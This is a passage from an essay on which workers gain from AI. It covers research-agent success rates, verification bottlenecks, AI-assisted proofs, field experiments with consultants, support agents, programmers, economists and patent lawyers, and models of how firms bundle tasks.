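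### What researchers at an AI company still do

Researchers at AI companies work on problems without a neat statement or a formal proof, so their experience is closer to that of other knowledge workers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main figures:

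- On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded 46 per cent of the time in October, up from 23 per cent in March.
- On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 per cent.
- Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

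Under the hierarchy formula, a rise in the success rate from 23 to 46 per cent lets one researcher cover 43 per cent more tasks, if each failure takes as much of the researcher's time as before. A researcher could cover 3.6 times as many monitoring tasks as coding tasks of this kind. OpenAI acknowledges that the improvement since March may partly reflect a change in what researchers delegate.

These success rates suggest that the agents, like people, are strong at some kinds of work and weak at others. This does not fit Ide and Talamàs's model, which assumes that a single number describes what an AI knows, so that whoever can solve a harder problem can also solve every easier one. An AI with uneven abilities can work as a subordinate on one task and outperform the expert on another in the same project, which makes it harder to predict who will gain.

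Use of the agents is very unequal. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. The ratio between the two had risen from about 7.6 to 9.6 in a month. This is consistent with the best researchers gaining most from AI, but it could also mean that some projects need more computing or that some people are less careful about how much they use. The figures don't measure how much the researchers produced.

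OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep these agents. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power or 40 per cent of its staff. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that researchers see AI both as a complement to their own work and as a possible substitute for some colleagues. OpenAI says that "humans are still central to AI development" (quoted in Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

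### Is verification a new weak link?

In the hierarchy model, workers know when a problem is too hard for them and pass it on. An AI agent may instead return a wrong answer that looks right. The expert then has to check every answer, including the correct ones.

Having to check the AI's work can undo most of the gain. Suppose AI agents replace the junior engineers in the earlier example and solve 90 per cent of cases, and the senior engineer spends four hours on each failure. If the agents reliably report their failures, the senior can cover 100 cases a week. If the senior must also spend an hour checking each case, the average case takes 1.4 hours and the senior can cover only 29. Verification is now the weak link, and an engineer who can check a case in half an hour would cover 44.

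*AI coding agents can modernize research software*, an article in The Decoder, describes a field report by OpenAI and academic partners. Agents could update and speed up old scientific software, but much of the work moved from writing code to verifying the results. The agents could not judge whether the science was right, so someone who knows the science has to do that. Because that skill is scarce, this kind of verification is likely to reward experts.

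Mathematics shows how quickly verification can become commoditised. Lean is a program that checks every step of a formally written proof. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and that the proof came with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Lean can check a proof of that length, which no person could do. People still need to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, but this takes far less training than checking the argument. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on finding the shortest routes through a network, also provides Lean files for its main results. Because anyone can run Lean, a mathematician's reputation for careful checking is worth less.

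Lean does not explain why a theorem is true. Aaronson wrote in October that almost nobody had understood any of the 372 proofs. Moshkovitz thought the Unique Games paper was impossible to read without AI help, and she had to ask an AI to assemble one key claim from statements scattered throughout the paper. By late November, Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, thought it might take years to understand the new solutions.

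Understanding AI's proofs is a scarce skill, which Khanna, Putterman and Song used when they simplified their algorithm. It becomes a weak link only if later work depends on people understanding earlier results. If AI can build on its own proofs, clear explanations will still help with teaching and satisfy people's curiosity, but progress will not depend on them.

Outside mathematics, verification may be getting harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the AI evaluation group METR, conclude that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. As AI's work gets more complicated, fewer people may be able to tell whether it is good.

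### Choosing the problem

People posed the problems that AI solved in 2026. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers in 2009, and *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how AI proved it in November 2026. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859.

Picking a famous open problem takes little expertise, because mathematicians have already agreed on which ones matter. In a comment on Aaronson's blog, Pace Nielsen described a website where people pool money and AI agents to search for a proof that P ≠ NP, the best-known open problem in computer science. Contributors need no mathematical judgement. For problems like this, the scarce inputs are computing power and access to the strongest models, which belong mainly to the AI companies.

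Solving a known problem also earns less recognition when many people can do it. In November, Yupan Liu used AI to help prove that two messages are as powerful as any larger number in a certain kind of quantum proof system. Aaronson thought that as recently as 2025 this would have been one of the top results in complexity theory, but days after it appeared, he had to remind himself that it had happened.

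An example shows how the returns to ability could change. Suppose two theorists each choose a problem worth 10. The value of each theorist's year is the value of the problem multiplied by the chance of solving it and the chance that the solution is correct.

- Without AI, the stronger theorist has a 10 per cent chance of solving it and a 95 per cent chance of being right. The weaker one's chances are 1 and 70 per cent. Their years are worth 0.95 and 0.07.
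- With AI that solves the problem 80 per cent of the time, and with people checking the result, their years are worth 7.6 and 5.6. The ratio falls from 13.6 to 1.4, but the gap grows from 0.88 to 2.
- If Lean does the checking, both years are worth 8 and the gap disappears.
- If the stronger theorist can also think of a new problem worth 30, the years are worth 24 and 8.

In the last case, the stronger theorist's lead comes entirely from asking a question nobody else had thought of. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb call this ability opportunity judgement. Moshkovitz imagined a future that would be "heavenly" for mathematicians with vision and creative ideas that AI could help them check and carry out. She did not say how many mathematicians that would include, and she meant the satisfaction of the work, not its pay.

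Some evidence suggests that people still have an advantage in deciding what to do. Mollick (2026) found in *The Overhang* that the strongest models could reliably do weeks of human work "when properly guided", and named deep knowledge, wide knowledge, taste and agency as the abilities to use with them. But AI already seems to make many smaller choices. When Mollick asked GPT-6 Astra to turn a text-only adventure game from 1977 into a three-dimensional one, the model had to decide what the places and monsters looked like. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that frontier agents still find research without a fixed goal difficult. It calls its findings tentative because it tested few cases and judging open-ended work leaves a lot to the evaluator's discretion.

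This advantage may not last. OpenAI is already using AI to speed up its research, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). If AI came to choose research questions as well as the best people do, the stronger theorist in the example would no longer lead in any of the three factors.

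## Experiments on who gains from AI at work

Since 2023, economists have tested these ideas by giving some workers an AI tool and comparing their output with that of people doing the same work without it. Most early experiments found that weaker workers gained more, but some studies found the opposite. The quality of the AI cannot fully explain the disagreement, because two experiments with opposite results, one with management consultants and one with Kenyan business owners, both used OpenAI's GPT-4.

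### Support agents, writers and consultants

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer support agents for a business software company while it was introducing an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The assistant followed each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. Agents with the assistant solved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average, and less experienced and less skilled agents solved 30 per cent more. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their chats fell slightly.

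Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it. Because the strongest agents' output hardly changed, the gap between strong and weak agents narrowed both as a difference and as a ratio. For example, suppose a strong agent solves 3 problems an hour and a weak one solves 2. If the weak agent's output rises by 30 per cent to 2.6 and the strong agent's stays at 3, the difference falls from 1 to 0.4 and the ratio from 1.5 to 1.15.

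The assistant seems to have passed on what the best agents already knew. Weaker agents' messages came to resemble those of stronger agents. The gains were largest for moderately rare problems, which individual agents had seldom met but for which the system had enough examples to learn from. The best agents had little to learn from the suggestions but followed them more and more, which slightly lowered the quality of their chats.

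*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports similar evidence from a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. AI shortened chats and raised customers' ratings, but it seemed to disrupt the way the top agents worked.

In professional writing, too, the less skilled gained most. In *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave about 450 college-educated professionals short writing tasks from their own occupations and let half of them use an early version of ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40 per cent less time, and the quality of their work was 18 per cent higher. ChatGPT mostly replaced effort. According to a summary of the experiment, people spent less of their time on rough drafts and more on ideas and editing.

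In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) tested the April 2023 version of GPT-4 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, which hires about 1 per cent of its applicants. About half of the consultants worked on 18 small tasks involved in inventing and marketing a new shoe. The researchers had chosen these tasks because GPT-4 was good at them. On a scale of 1 to 10, graders gave consultants without AI an average of 4.4, those with GPT-4 an average of 5.7, and those who also got a short introduction to using it an average of 5.9.

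Every consultant had first done a similar task without AI. Consultants in the bottom half on that task improved by 43 per cent when they used GPT-4, and those in the top half by 17 per cent. The gap in points almost certainly narrowed too, because it could have widened only if the top half had started with more than two and a half times the bottom half's score.

These two percentages probably overstate how much GPT-4 narrowed the gap between the consultants. They measure the change from each half's score on the earlier task to its score on the shoe tasks with AI. Some people land in the bottom half because they had a bad day, and they tend to do better next time with or without help. Scores on the earlier task were also only weakly related to scores on the shoe tasks. A consultant who scored one point higher on the earlier task scored only about 0.17 points higher on the shoe tasks, after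 adjusting for access to AI.

Scores varied at least as much in points among consultants with GPT-4 as among those without it, which the two percentages alone would not suggest. The *standard deviation*, which measures how far scores typically lie from their average, was 0.45 points among consultants without AI, 0.61 among those with GPT-4, and 0.52 among those who also had the introduction. Because GPT-4 also raised the average a great deal, the standard deviation stayed at about a tenth of the average score in all three groups.

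The other half of the consultants had to advise a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential. The researchers designed this task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong unless the consultant noticed details in a set of interviews. Without AI, 84 per cent of consultants recommended the right brand. With GPT-4, 71 per cent did, and with GPT-4 and the introduction, only 60 per cent. Graders found the answers written with AI more coherent. Many consultants accepted a persuasive wrong answer even though they were experts working on the kind of problem the firm uses in job interviews.

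These experiments used AI systems that are now outdated. GPT-3, early ChatGPT and the April 2023 version of GPT-4 were better than the weakest workers at many tasks but worse than the best, so the results fit Benzell and Myers's model. The model also predicts that gaps between workers will widen again once AI surpasses the best workers, but these experiments cannot test that.

### An education gap

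Studies inside one firm compare people whom the same employer has already selected. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) instead recruited 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45 through survey companies, between September and November 2025, to study how AI affects the productivity gap between people with different amounts of schooling. The less educated group had finished high school and less than half of a further degree, if any. The more educated group had completed more than half of one.

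Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem. They had to study several sources of information and write a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. Some had an assistant based on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and others had no AI. The best performers earned about $18 in supermarket gift cards, several times the hourly minimum wage.

Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in that group did better than about 71 per cent of the less educated group. AI raised the less educated group's score by 1.24 standard deviations and the more educated group's by 0.83, which cut the gap by three-quarters, to 0.14.

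Less educated people with AI scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher than more educated people without it. The scores have no natural zero, so the groups can be compared by the difference between their scores but not by the ratio.

The chat logs help explain why some of the gap remained. Both groups got a lot of help from the assistant, but the more educated participants wrote more detailed requests and organised the work better. The task still required people to judge the assistant's suggestions and fit them together.

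Cruces and colleagues then took the assistant away and asked everyone about the problem they had just worked on. Less educated participants who had used AI scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than less educated participants who had not, so they kept a small part of their gain. They still scored 0.20 standard deviations below the more educated participants who had used AI. People who relied heavily on the assistant did well on the main task whether or not they put in effort, but they did much better on the later questions only if they had also worked hard.

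### When stronger workers gain more

Otis, Clarke, Delecourt, Holtz and Koning randomly gave some of 640 small-business owners in Kenya an assistant based on GPT-4 that offered business advice. shyanming's newsletter essay *The Selection Problem* reports that the assistant had no detectable effect on revenue or profit on average, but that owners whose businesses were already doing well gained and those whose businesses were doing badly ended up somewhat worse off. The effect on the weakest performers was nearly a quarter of a standard deviation below the effect on the strongest. The gap between them therefore widened both as a difference and as a ratio.

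Stronger and weaker owners differed in which pieces of advice they chose and put into practice. The researchers found that the stronger owners neither asked better questions nor received better advice. This is the clearest experimental evidence that AI can raise the returns to judgement.

However, it does not show what the stronger owners were better at. An owner with more savings or a better location can carry out good advice that a struggling owner cannot afford to follow, so some of what looks like better judgement may be the effect of having more money.

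In the university debating competition, where AI helped the stronger debaters more, users also had to decide what to do with AI's suggestions. Until 2025, a study of materials scientists seemed to offer the strongest support for this view. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported in late 2024 that an AI tool had nearly doubled the output of the best scientists in a large company's laboratory and done little for the weakest, because the best were better at picking out promising materials.

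In May 2025 MIT disowned the paper, saying it had no confidence in the data or the research, so the paper's figures are not reliable. Earlier essays that relied on it have lost that support. When Project Syndicate's *AI in the Office* argued in March 2025 that newer evidence favoured top performers, the paper was among the best-known results of that kind. That claim now depends on other evidence, such as the Kenyan experiment.

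### Programmers, from autocomplete to agents

Researchers have studied programmers more than any other occupation, and their findings conflict on how the gains from AI vary with experience. The first widely used tools completed lines of code as the programmer typed. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui and colleagues) reports three field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which such a tool raised the number of completed tasks by 26 per cent. Less experienced developers gained more.

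Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* reports that in an early 2025 trial by METR, experienced developers working on software they knew well took 19 per cent longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR later could not reliably estimate how large the gains had become. The tools tested in the trial are now out of date, but the result shows that someone who is already very good at a task can lose time by instructing and checking an AI that is worse at it.

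Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers across three generations of AI coding tools between 2022 and 2026. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Their main measure was the *commit*, a saved bundle of related changes to a program. Commits rose by about 40 per cent with autocomplete, 140 per cent when developers added agents that work alongside them, and 180 per cent when they also used agents that work alone. Less active developers gained more, but very active ones also gained a lot.

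The gains shrank at each later stage of the work. Developers who used all three kinds of tool produced 17 times as many lines of code, but only 2.5 times as many *pull requests* (proposed changes that other people review) and 1.3 times as many finished releases. Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. At that elasticity, in the two-task formula for weak links, even an unlimited improvement in one task raises output by only 26 per cent if the tasks have equal weight and start at equal quality.

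An experiment that measures output by the amount of code written can show a weaker programmer catching up even when the gap in finished software has hardly changed. People who are good at reviewing code and deciding what to release work at the weak link. The comparison was not randomised, so people may have adopted the tool just when they were about to write more code, although before adoption their activity had followed the same trend as the comparison group's.

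Daniotti and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about experience in a study of more than 160,000 developers. As Cruces and colleagues summarise it, experienced developers made most of the gains and early-career developers gained little. Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions of experience. For example, a developer who is rarely active on a public website may be a senior engineer whose work is mostly private.

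*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on coding assistants, finds that junior developers appear to benefit more than senior developers, though the studies disagree. Some find smaller gains for senior developers, others find no effect or a loss of productivity, and one finds that only experienced developers benefit. The gains also tend to be smaller on more complex tasks.

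Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) defines skill differently, as how well a user understands the task at hand, whatever their job. The company had a model rate this understanding in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. An accountant who has never written a program but knows exactly which rules it must enforce counts as an expert at that task. In a typical session, users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and only 20 per cent of those about how to do it.

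| | Novice at the task | Intermediate or above |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions that succeeded, with hard evidence such as passing tests | 15% | 28–33% |
| Sessions that succeeded at least partly | 77% | 91–92% |
| Troubled sessions that the user abandoned | 19% | 5–7% |

Experts also got about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output from each instruction, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for novices. These figures compare different sessions. Most of the difference in success was between novices and people with a working knowledge of the subject, and deep expertise added little beyond that.

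Training as a programmer mattered much less. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34 per cent of the time and everyone else 29 per cent. This five-point gap did not change over the seven months. Writing code is becoming a commoditised task in these sessions, but users who know what the code should do still succeed more often.

Anthropic's figures show that expertise matters when people use agents, but not whether it matters more than before. A novice with no agent would probably have finished very few of these tasks, so the agent may have narrowed the absolute gap even though experts now succeed twice as often. The expertise ratings also came from the same transcripts as the outcomes, so a user whom Claude keeps correcting in a session that goes badly may look like more of a novice than they are.

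### Economists with and without assistants

EconoTimes' *Study Links AI Exposure to Narrower Support Gap, Wider Seniority Gap* describes a 2026 paper by Tianyu Jiang and Yuqing Wang of the University of Michigan. They combined the publication records of economists in the National Bureau of Economic Research, a large American research network, with estimates of AI use from the text of papers and a survey of 227 academic economists.

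Jiang and Wang found that where exposure to AI was greater, the output of economists who had research assistants was less far ahead of the output of those who had none, but the gap between senior and junior researchers was wider. Junior researchers used AI more and were more likely to use agents, so a difference in use cannot explain the wider gap. Jiang and Wang conclude that senior researchers got more out of AI. They found only weak evidence that AI raised the average output of working papers.

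Kremer's model, which multiplies qualities, can produce both results at once. Suppose the value of a paper is the quality of its idea times the quality of its execution. A senior economist has ideas of quality 0.9 and a junior one 0.6. Execution reaches 0.9 with research assistants but only 0.5 when an economist works alone. AI then lets economists without assistants reach 0.9 too.

| | Senior, before AI | Junior, before AI | Senior, with AI | Junior, with AI |
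|---|---|---|---|---|
| With assistants | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Without assistants | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.54 |

AI removes the gap between people with and without assistants. The gap between senior and junior economists without assistants grows from 0.15 to 0.27, although the ratio stays at 1.5. In Jiang and Wang's own model, gaps can also narrow at first and widen later if AI gets better at conceptual work.

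The study relies on differences in exposure, not random assignment, so other changes since 2022 could explain some of these patterns. Its result on seniority also conflicts with an earlier study by Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025), which compared social and behavioural scientists who had started using generative AI with similar ones who had not. The AI users published more papers, in slightly better journals. *GenAI Is Already Boosting Scientific Output. We Should Embrace It* (2026), the team's summary in ProMarket, reports particularly large gains for early-career researchers and people working outside English-speaking countries. A junior researcher who writes in a second language may gain most from help with writing. In a field where most people already write well in English, that help is worth less and the quality of the idea matters more.

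*AI and the research assistant* (2026) examines records of 56,585 economics papers. Papers whose authors disclosed using AI thanked 0.55 more assistants by name than the same economists' other papers, and were about a tenth longer. Papers without such a disclosure thanked an average of 0.83 assistants. AI did not necessarily cause the extra hiring, because large projects may need both more assistants and more AI. But the finding complicates the idea that AI simply replaces assistants.

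### Why AI narrows some gaps and widens others

Who gains from AI depends largely on whether workers can use its output without changes. When AI gives a good answer, everyone who accepts it performs at roughly the same level. But when some of its suggestions are good and others bad, the result depends on how well the worker can tell them apart.

Suppose a worker accepts the AI's answer unless they notice that it is wrong, and then does the work themselves. The AI is right in a share a of cases. The worker catches a share d of its mistakes and gets a share q of cases right alone. With AI, the share of cases they get right is:

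a + (1 − a) × d × q

A weaker worker gets 50 per cent of cases right without AI and catches one in ten of the AI's mistakes, while a stronger worker gets 80 per cent right without AI and catches nine in ten.

| How often the AI is right | Weaker worker | Stronger worker | Difference, in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50% | 80% | 30 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 90.5% | 97.2% | 6.7 | 1.07 |
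| 70% | 71.5% | 91.6% | 20.1 | 1.28 |
| 40% | 43.0% | 83.2% | 40.2 | 1.93 |

When the AI is usually right, both workers gain and the gap almost closes. When it is right only 40 per cent of the time, the stronger worker still gains slightly, the weaker one does worse than without it, and the gap widens. With these numbers, the gap widens when the AI is right less than about 55 per cent of the time. This simplified formula leaves out the time that checking takes and the chance that someone rejects a correct answer.

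The experiments that narrowed gaps mostly used tasks near the top of the table. Support agents could send a suggested reply, professionals could hand in ChatGPT's draft, and GPT-4 gave good answers about shoes without much guidance. The Argentine task was harder because participants had to combine several sources, and some of the gap remained. In Kenya, some of the advice suited the business better than the rest, and the owners had to choose which to follow. Strong owners gained and weak ones lost, which matches the bottom row.

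The economists and Anthropic's users also fit, because AI did much of the execution and the value of that work depended on the person's knowledge. The difference between novices and intermediates was much larger than that between intermediates and experts. A working knowledge of a subject may be enough to catch most of an agent's mistakes.

Other results fit less well. The formula assumes that strong workers are good at spotting AI's mistakes, but many of the consultants who advised on brands missed GPT-4's error, although they were very able. Those who had received an introduction to GPT-4 did worse than those who had not, so knowing how to use the tool may have made them trust it too much. An analysis that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite found that, across more than 100 experiments, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person and the AI would have done alone.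 Knowing when to rely on AI therefore seems to be partly a separate skill.

The formula doesn't fully explain the METR result because it leaves out the time spent finding and fixing the AI's mistakes. Experienced developers could probably spot these mistakes in software they knew well, but finding and fixing them took longer than writing the code themselves.

The evidence is also mixed for Benzell and Myers's prediction that AI can widen gaps inside a selective firm even if it narrows them in the general population. The Argentine experiment, which drew on the general population, found that AI narrowed a gap. But Boston Consulting Group is highly selective, and GPT-4 helped its weaker consultants more. The firm may sort workers too imperfectly for the prediction to hold, or the flaw in how the researchers compared the two halves may have hidden a widening gap.

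Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, uses the support-agent and Argentine studies to suggest that junior accountants may catch up with senior ones and average programmers with star ones. This inference is sound for the parts of these jobs where AI can supply the answers, but much weaker for deciding how a client should structure a business or which program to build.

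As AI improves, more tasks move towards the top of the table, and the gap on each should shrink. But people also start to use AI for harder work. Over the seven months Anthropic studied, the estimated value of the typical task rose by about a quarter. If people keep giving AI tasks it often fails at, differences in judgement will keep mattering even though the old tasks have become easier.

### Ceilings, adoption and learning

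A test's maximum score can make AI appear to narrow the gap between workers when it doesn't. Suppose two workers' reports would earn 9 and 6 out of 10 without AI, and AI improves both by 3 points. The better report would deserve 12 but can only score 10, while the other scores 9, so the measured gap shrinks from 3 points to 1.

The maximum score probably hid few gains in quality. Consultants with GPT-4 averaged less than 6 out of 10, and Cruces and colleagues found that scores with AI stayed well spread out. The limit is a more serious problem for measuring quantity. Consultants without AI completed 82 per cent of the 18 shoe tasks and those with GPT-4 completed 91 to 93 per cent, so anyone who would have finished them all without help had no room to improve. Profit has no such maximum, which may be one reason the Kenyan experiment could detect gains among the strongest business owners.

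The tasks themselves also limit, less obviously, how far capable workers can stand out. A support agent cannot do better than solve the customer's problem, and a reply to an imaginary boss cannot show that its writer would have spotted a new market. Experiments need tasks whose results graders can compare, which favours work with recognisable right answers. AI also sets a minimum level of performance on this kind of work.

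Most experiments also tell one group to use AI, and usually show them how. Imas points out in *Who Uses AI (and How)?* that studies designed this way tend to find an equalising effect. Outside experiments, people choose whether to use AI and have to teach themselves. shyanming describes Danish records showing that women, older workers and longer-serving workers use these tools substantially less, even compared with colleagues who do identical work. Lower use among the longest-serving workers could by itself narrow the gap between them and newer colleagues, but if the most able workers in each group adopt AI first, gaps would widen even when the tool helps everyone equally.

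Skill in using AI also varies. In *Generative AI And The Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan randomly assigned people to study a technical subject by themselves with a language model or with ordinary materials. The model raised average performance, but the gains depended on how well people could state what they wanted, interpret the answers and refine them. Light training and guidance reduced the spread without lowering the average. The introduction that some of the consultants received also reduced the spread on the shoe tasks, and it raised the average. A gap that comes from unfamiliarity with the tool could therefore fade as people learn to use it.

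Experiments that give workers an AI tool also keep every worker in the job. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, notes that they cannot capture an employer's decision to stop giving a task to people. An employer may no longer need novices for a task even if they catch up with experts at it in an experiment.

Most experiments last hours or days, so they can't show much about what workers learn. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied a longer period, and could observe learning because the assistant sometimes broke down. During these outages, agents who had used it were still more productive than before they got it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely, so they seem to have learned the answers.

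Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, tested whether AI also teaches judgement. They gave two-thirds of 133 patent lawyers at 11 American law firms an unreleased drafting assistant from Google. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, the lawyers drafted patents from simulated inventions after 10 and 90 days, and patent attorneys from another firm graded the drafts without knowing who had used AI. After 90 days, the assistant had raised draft quality by 0.38 standard deviations.

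The researchers then tested the lawyers' judgement without the assistant. On average, those with seven or more years in practice had improved, while the less experienced lawyers had not. Autor called AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer". The sample was small, Google paid the study's direct costs, and six of the seven authors work there. Google's interests would seem to favour a finding that the tool helps everyone learn, so its involvement is unlikely to explain the result for junior lawyers.

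The patent lawyers and the support agents may have learned different things. A support agent can remember which fix a certain error message needs, but a patent lawyer has to judge how broadly to word a claim for an invention nobody has described before. Reading a good draft may teach that judgment only to someone who already understands why the draft is good. If so, AI could narrow the gap in what junior and senior lawyers produce this year while widening the gap in what they can do without it.

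## Teams, firms and the hiring of junior staff

Most experiments change workers' tools but not their jobs. Firms can also redesign jobs to deal with weak links, an option Kremer's model leaves out. In that model, each task has one worker, so a firm can protect itself from a weak link only by hiring someone better. A firm that redesigns its jobs may be able to give the weak task to a machine, put a stronger colleague in charge of it, or remove a handoff between workers.

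### One check for several steps

In the model by Demirer and colleagues, giving AI several steps in a row saves checking. When AI does a single step, a worker has to check the result and start again if it is wrong. When AI does several neighbouring steps in a row, the worker checks only the final result. On average this takes:

worker's time = time to instruct the AI and check once ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

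Each q is the AI's chance of getting that step right. One of their examples has three steps, with times that we can read as minutes:

| Step | Time by hand | Worker's time for one AI attempt | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

A worker who decides on each step separately does the first two by hand and uses AI for the third, taking 35.4 minutes in total. If AI does all three in a row, the worker needs only 15.6 minutes, even though doing the second step by hand would take about half as long as using AI for that step alone.

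The second step is a weak link for the AI, and in Kremer's model it would spoil most of the output. Here it adds time instead, because the worker repeats the three steps until they succeed, which takes about four attempts. This holds only if the worker notices every failure, as the model assumes. If the worker missed one failure in ten, 22 per cent of the work they accepted would be bad, compared with 3 per cent if they missed one in a hundred. Those figures would fall to 1.1 and 0.1 per cent if the AI's chance of completing all three steps rose to 90 per cent. A careful checker is therefore worth most when firms give AI long runs of work that it often gets wrong.

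The order of the steps also matters. In another example from Demirer and colleagues, a job has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the good and bad steps alternate, the firm does best without AI, and the job takes 28 minutes. If the two good steps are next to each other, AI does both with one check, and the job takes about 24 minutes. They found the same tendency in business processes that practitioners had documented. Among processes with the same share of steps suited to AI, those where the suitable steps were scattered tended to use AI for fewer of them.

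### What the person who checks can earn

Over a longer period, the firm can also decide who does what. In the model, a job's hourly pay is the sum of the skills that its tasks require, so the firm pays for all of those skills even while the worker is using only some of them. Demirer and colleagues give the example of a university paying a professor's rate for the minutes a professor spends wiping the board. Finding a cheaper person and explaining what to do would hold up the lecture and cost more. They call this cost a hand-off.

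The effect of AI on a top performer depends on how much skill it takes to check its work. Suppose a data scientist defines a business question, fetches the data, builds an analysis, writes a report and presents it. These steps require skills worth $10, $5, $20, $10 and $10 an hour, so the job pays $55. AI then does the three middle steps, and the data scientist checks only the finished report. If checking takes skill worth $10, the job now pays $30, and the firm can hire someone less skilled to do it. If a proper check requires deeper knowledge of the analysis, worth $40, the job pays $60.

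Pay rises only if checking takes more skill than the automated steps did. Someone who stood out for building analyses loses that advantage whether or not pay rises, unless the same ability makes them better at checking. In the model, having more skill than a step requires earns nothing extra, because anyone with the necessary skill completes the step in the same time and catches every error. If checks were imperfect, an unusually careful person could earn more.

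Demirer and colleagues do not predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower. AI reduces the skill that each task takes, which makes it cheaper to give one person many tasks. But it can also make hand-offs cheaper, for example by summarising what the previous person did, and this makes it easier to divide the work. In one of their examples, three tasks require skills of 3, 1 and 2 and take 1, 2 and 2 hours. Handing the work over takes 3 hours after the first task and half an hour after the second. A firm's cost for each job is its total skill multiplied by its total time, including any hand-off:

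- Three separate jobs cost 3 × 4 + 1 × 2.5 + 2 × 2 = 18.5.
- Combining the first two tasks costs 4 × 3.5 + 2 × 2 = 18, so the firm combines them.
- If AI shortened the first hand-off to 2.5 hours, three separate jobs would cost 17, and the firm would split them.

### When a job splits and when it widens

Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, uses a different rule for pay. He ranks tasks by the expertise they require, and a job's wage depends only on its most expert task. Keeping an easier task in the job means paying that wage for easier work, but giving it to someone else means that person has to reconstruct what has already happened.

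For example, a consultant costs $100 an hour and an assistant $30. A task takes either of them ten hours, but the assistant needs 25 more to learn the background. The consultant would cost $1,000 and the assistant $1,050, so the consultant does the task. If AI prepares a briefing that cuts the assistant's extra time to 15 hours, the assistant would cost $750 and gets the task instead, so AI has changed both jobs without automating any part of either.

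Automating a task inside a job tends to split the job if the machine has a standard interface that anyone can operate. If operating the machine takes knowledge that only the job's holder has, the job can widen instead. Gans also finds that a top job can survive while the less expert job that used to include the automated task disappears. In the consulting example, suppose software can do the assistant's task with two hours of guidance from someone who knows the client. The consultant can provide that guidance for $200, while the assistant would first need 15 hours of background, bringing the cost to $510, so the firm no longer needs the assistant for this work.

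The consultant's hourly pay doesn't change, because the hardest part of the job is the same as before. In this model, top performers are more likely than others to keep their jobs, but losing their easier tasks does not by itself raise their pay. They earn more only if their hardest task becomes more demanding or the market price of that expertise rises. With the focus effect, by contrast, the time saved makes the remaining work better and therefore more valuable.

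The two pay rules can give different results for the same change. If a job's tasks require skills worth $30, $20 and $10 an hour, the rule that adds up skills sets pay at $60, and automating the $20 task cuts it to $40. Under Gans's rule, pay stays at $30. Adding up skills makes more sense when tasks draw on separate abilities, such as a professor's research and teaching. Gans's rule fits better when anyone who can do the hardest task can also do the others.

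When a firm redesigns a job, it also determines which kind of talent it rewards. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans imagines a hospital where AI has started to read scans. The hospital could create one broad role that combines advising doctors with overseeing the AI, or it could give these tasks to two specialists. A radiologist who is excellent at advising doctors but poor at overseeing software would have a weak link in the broad role and would do better as a specialist adviser. The broad role would suit someone who is good at both tasks.

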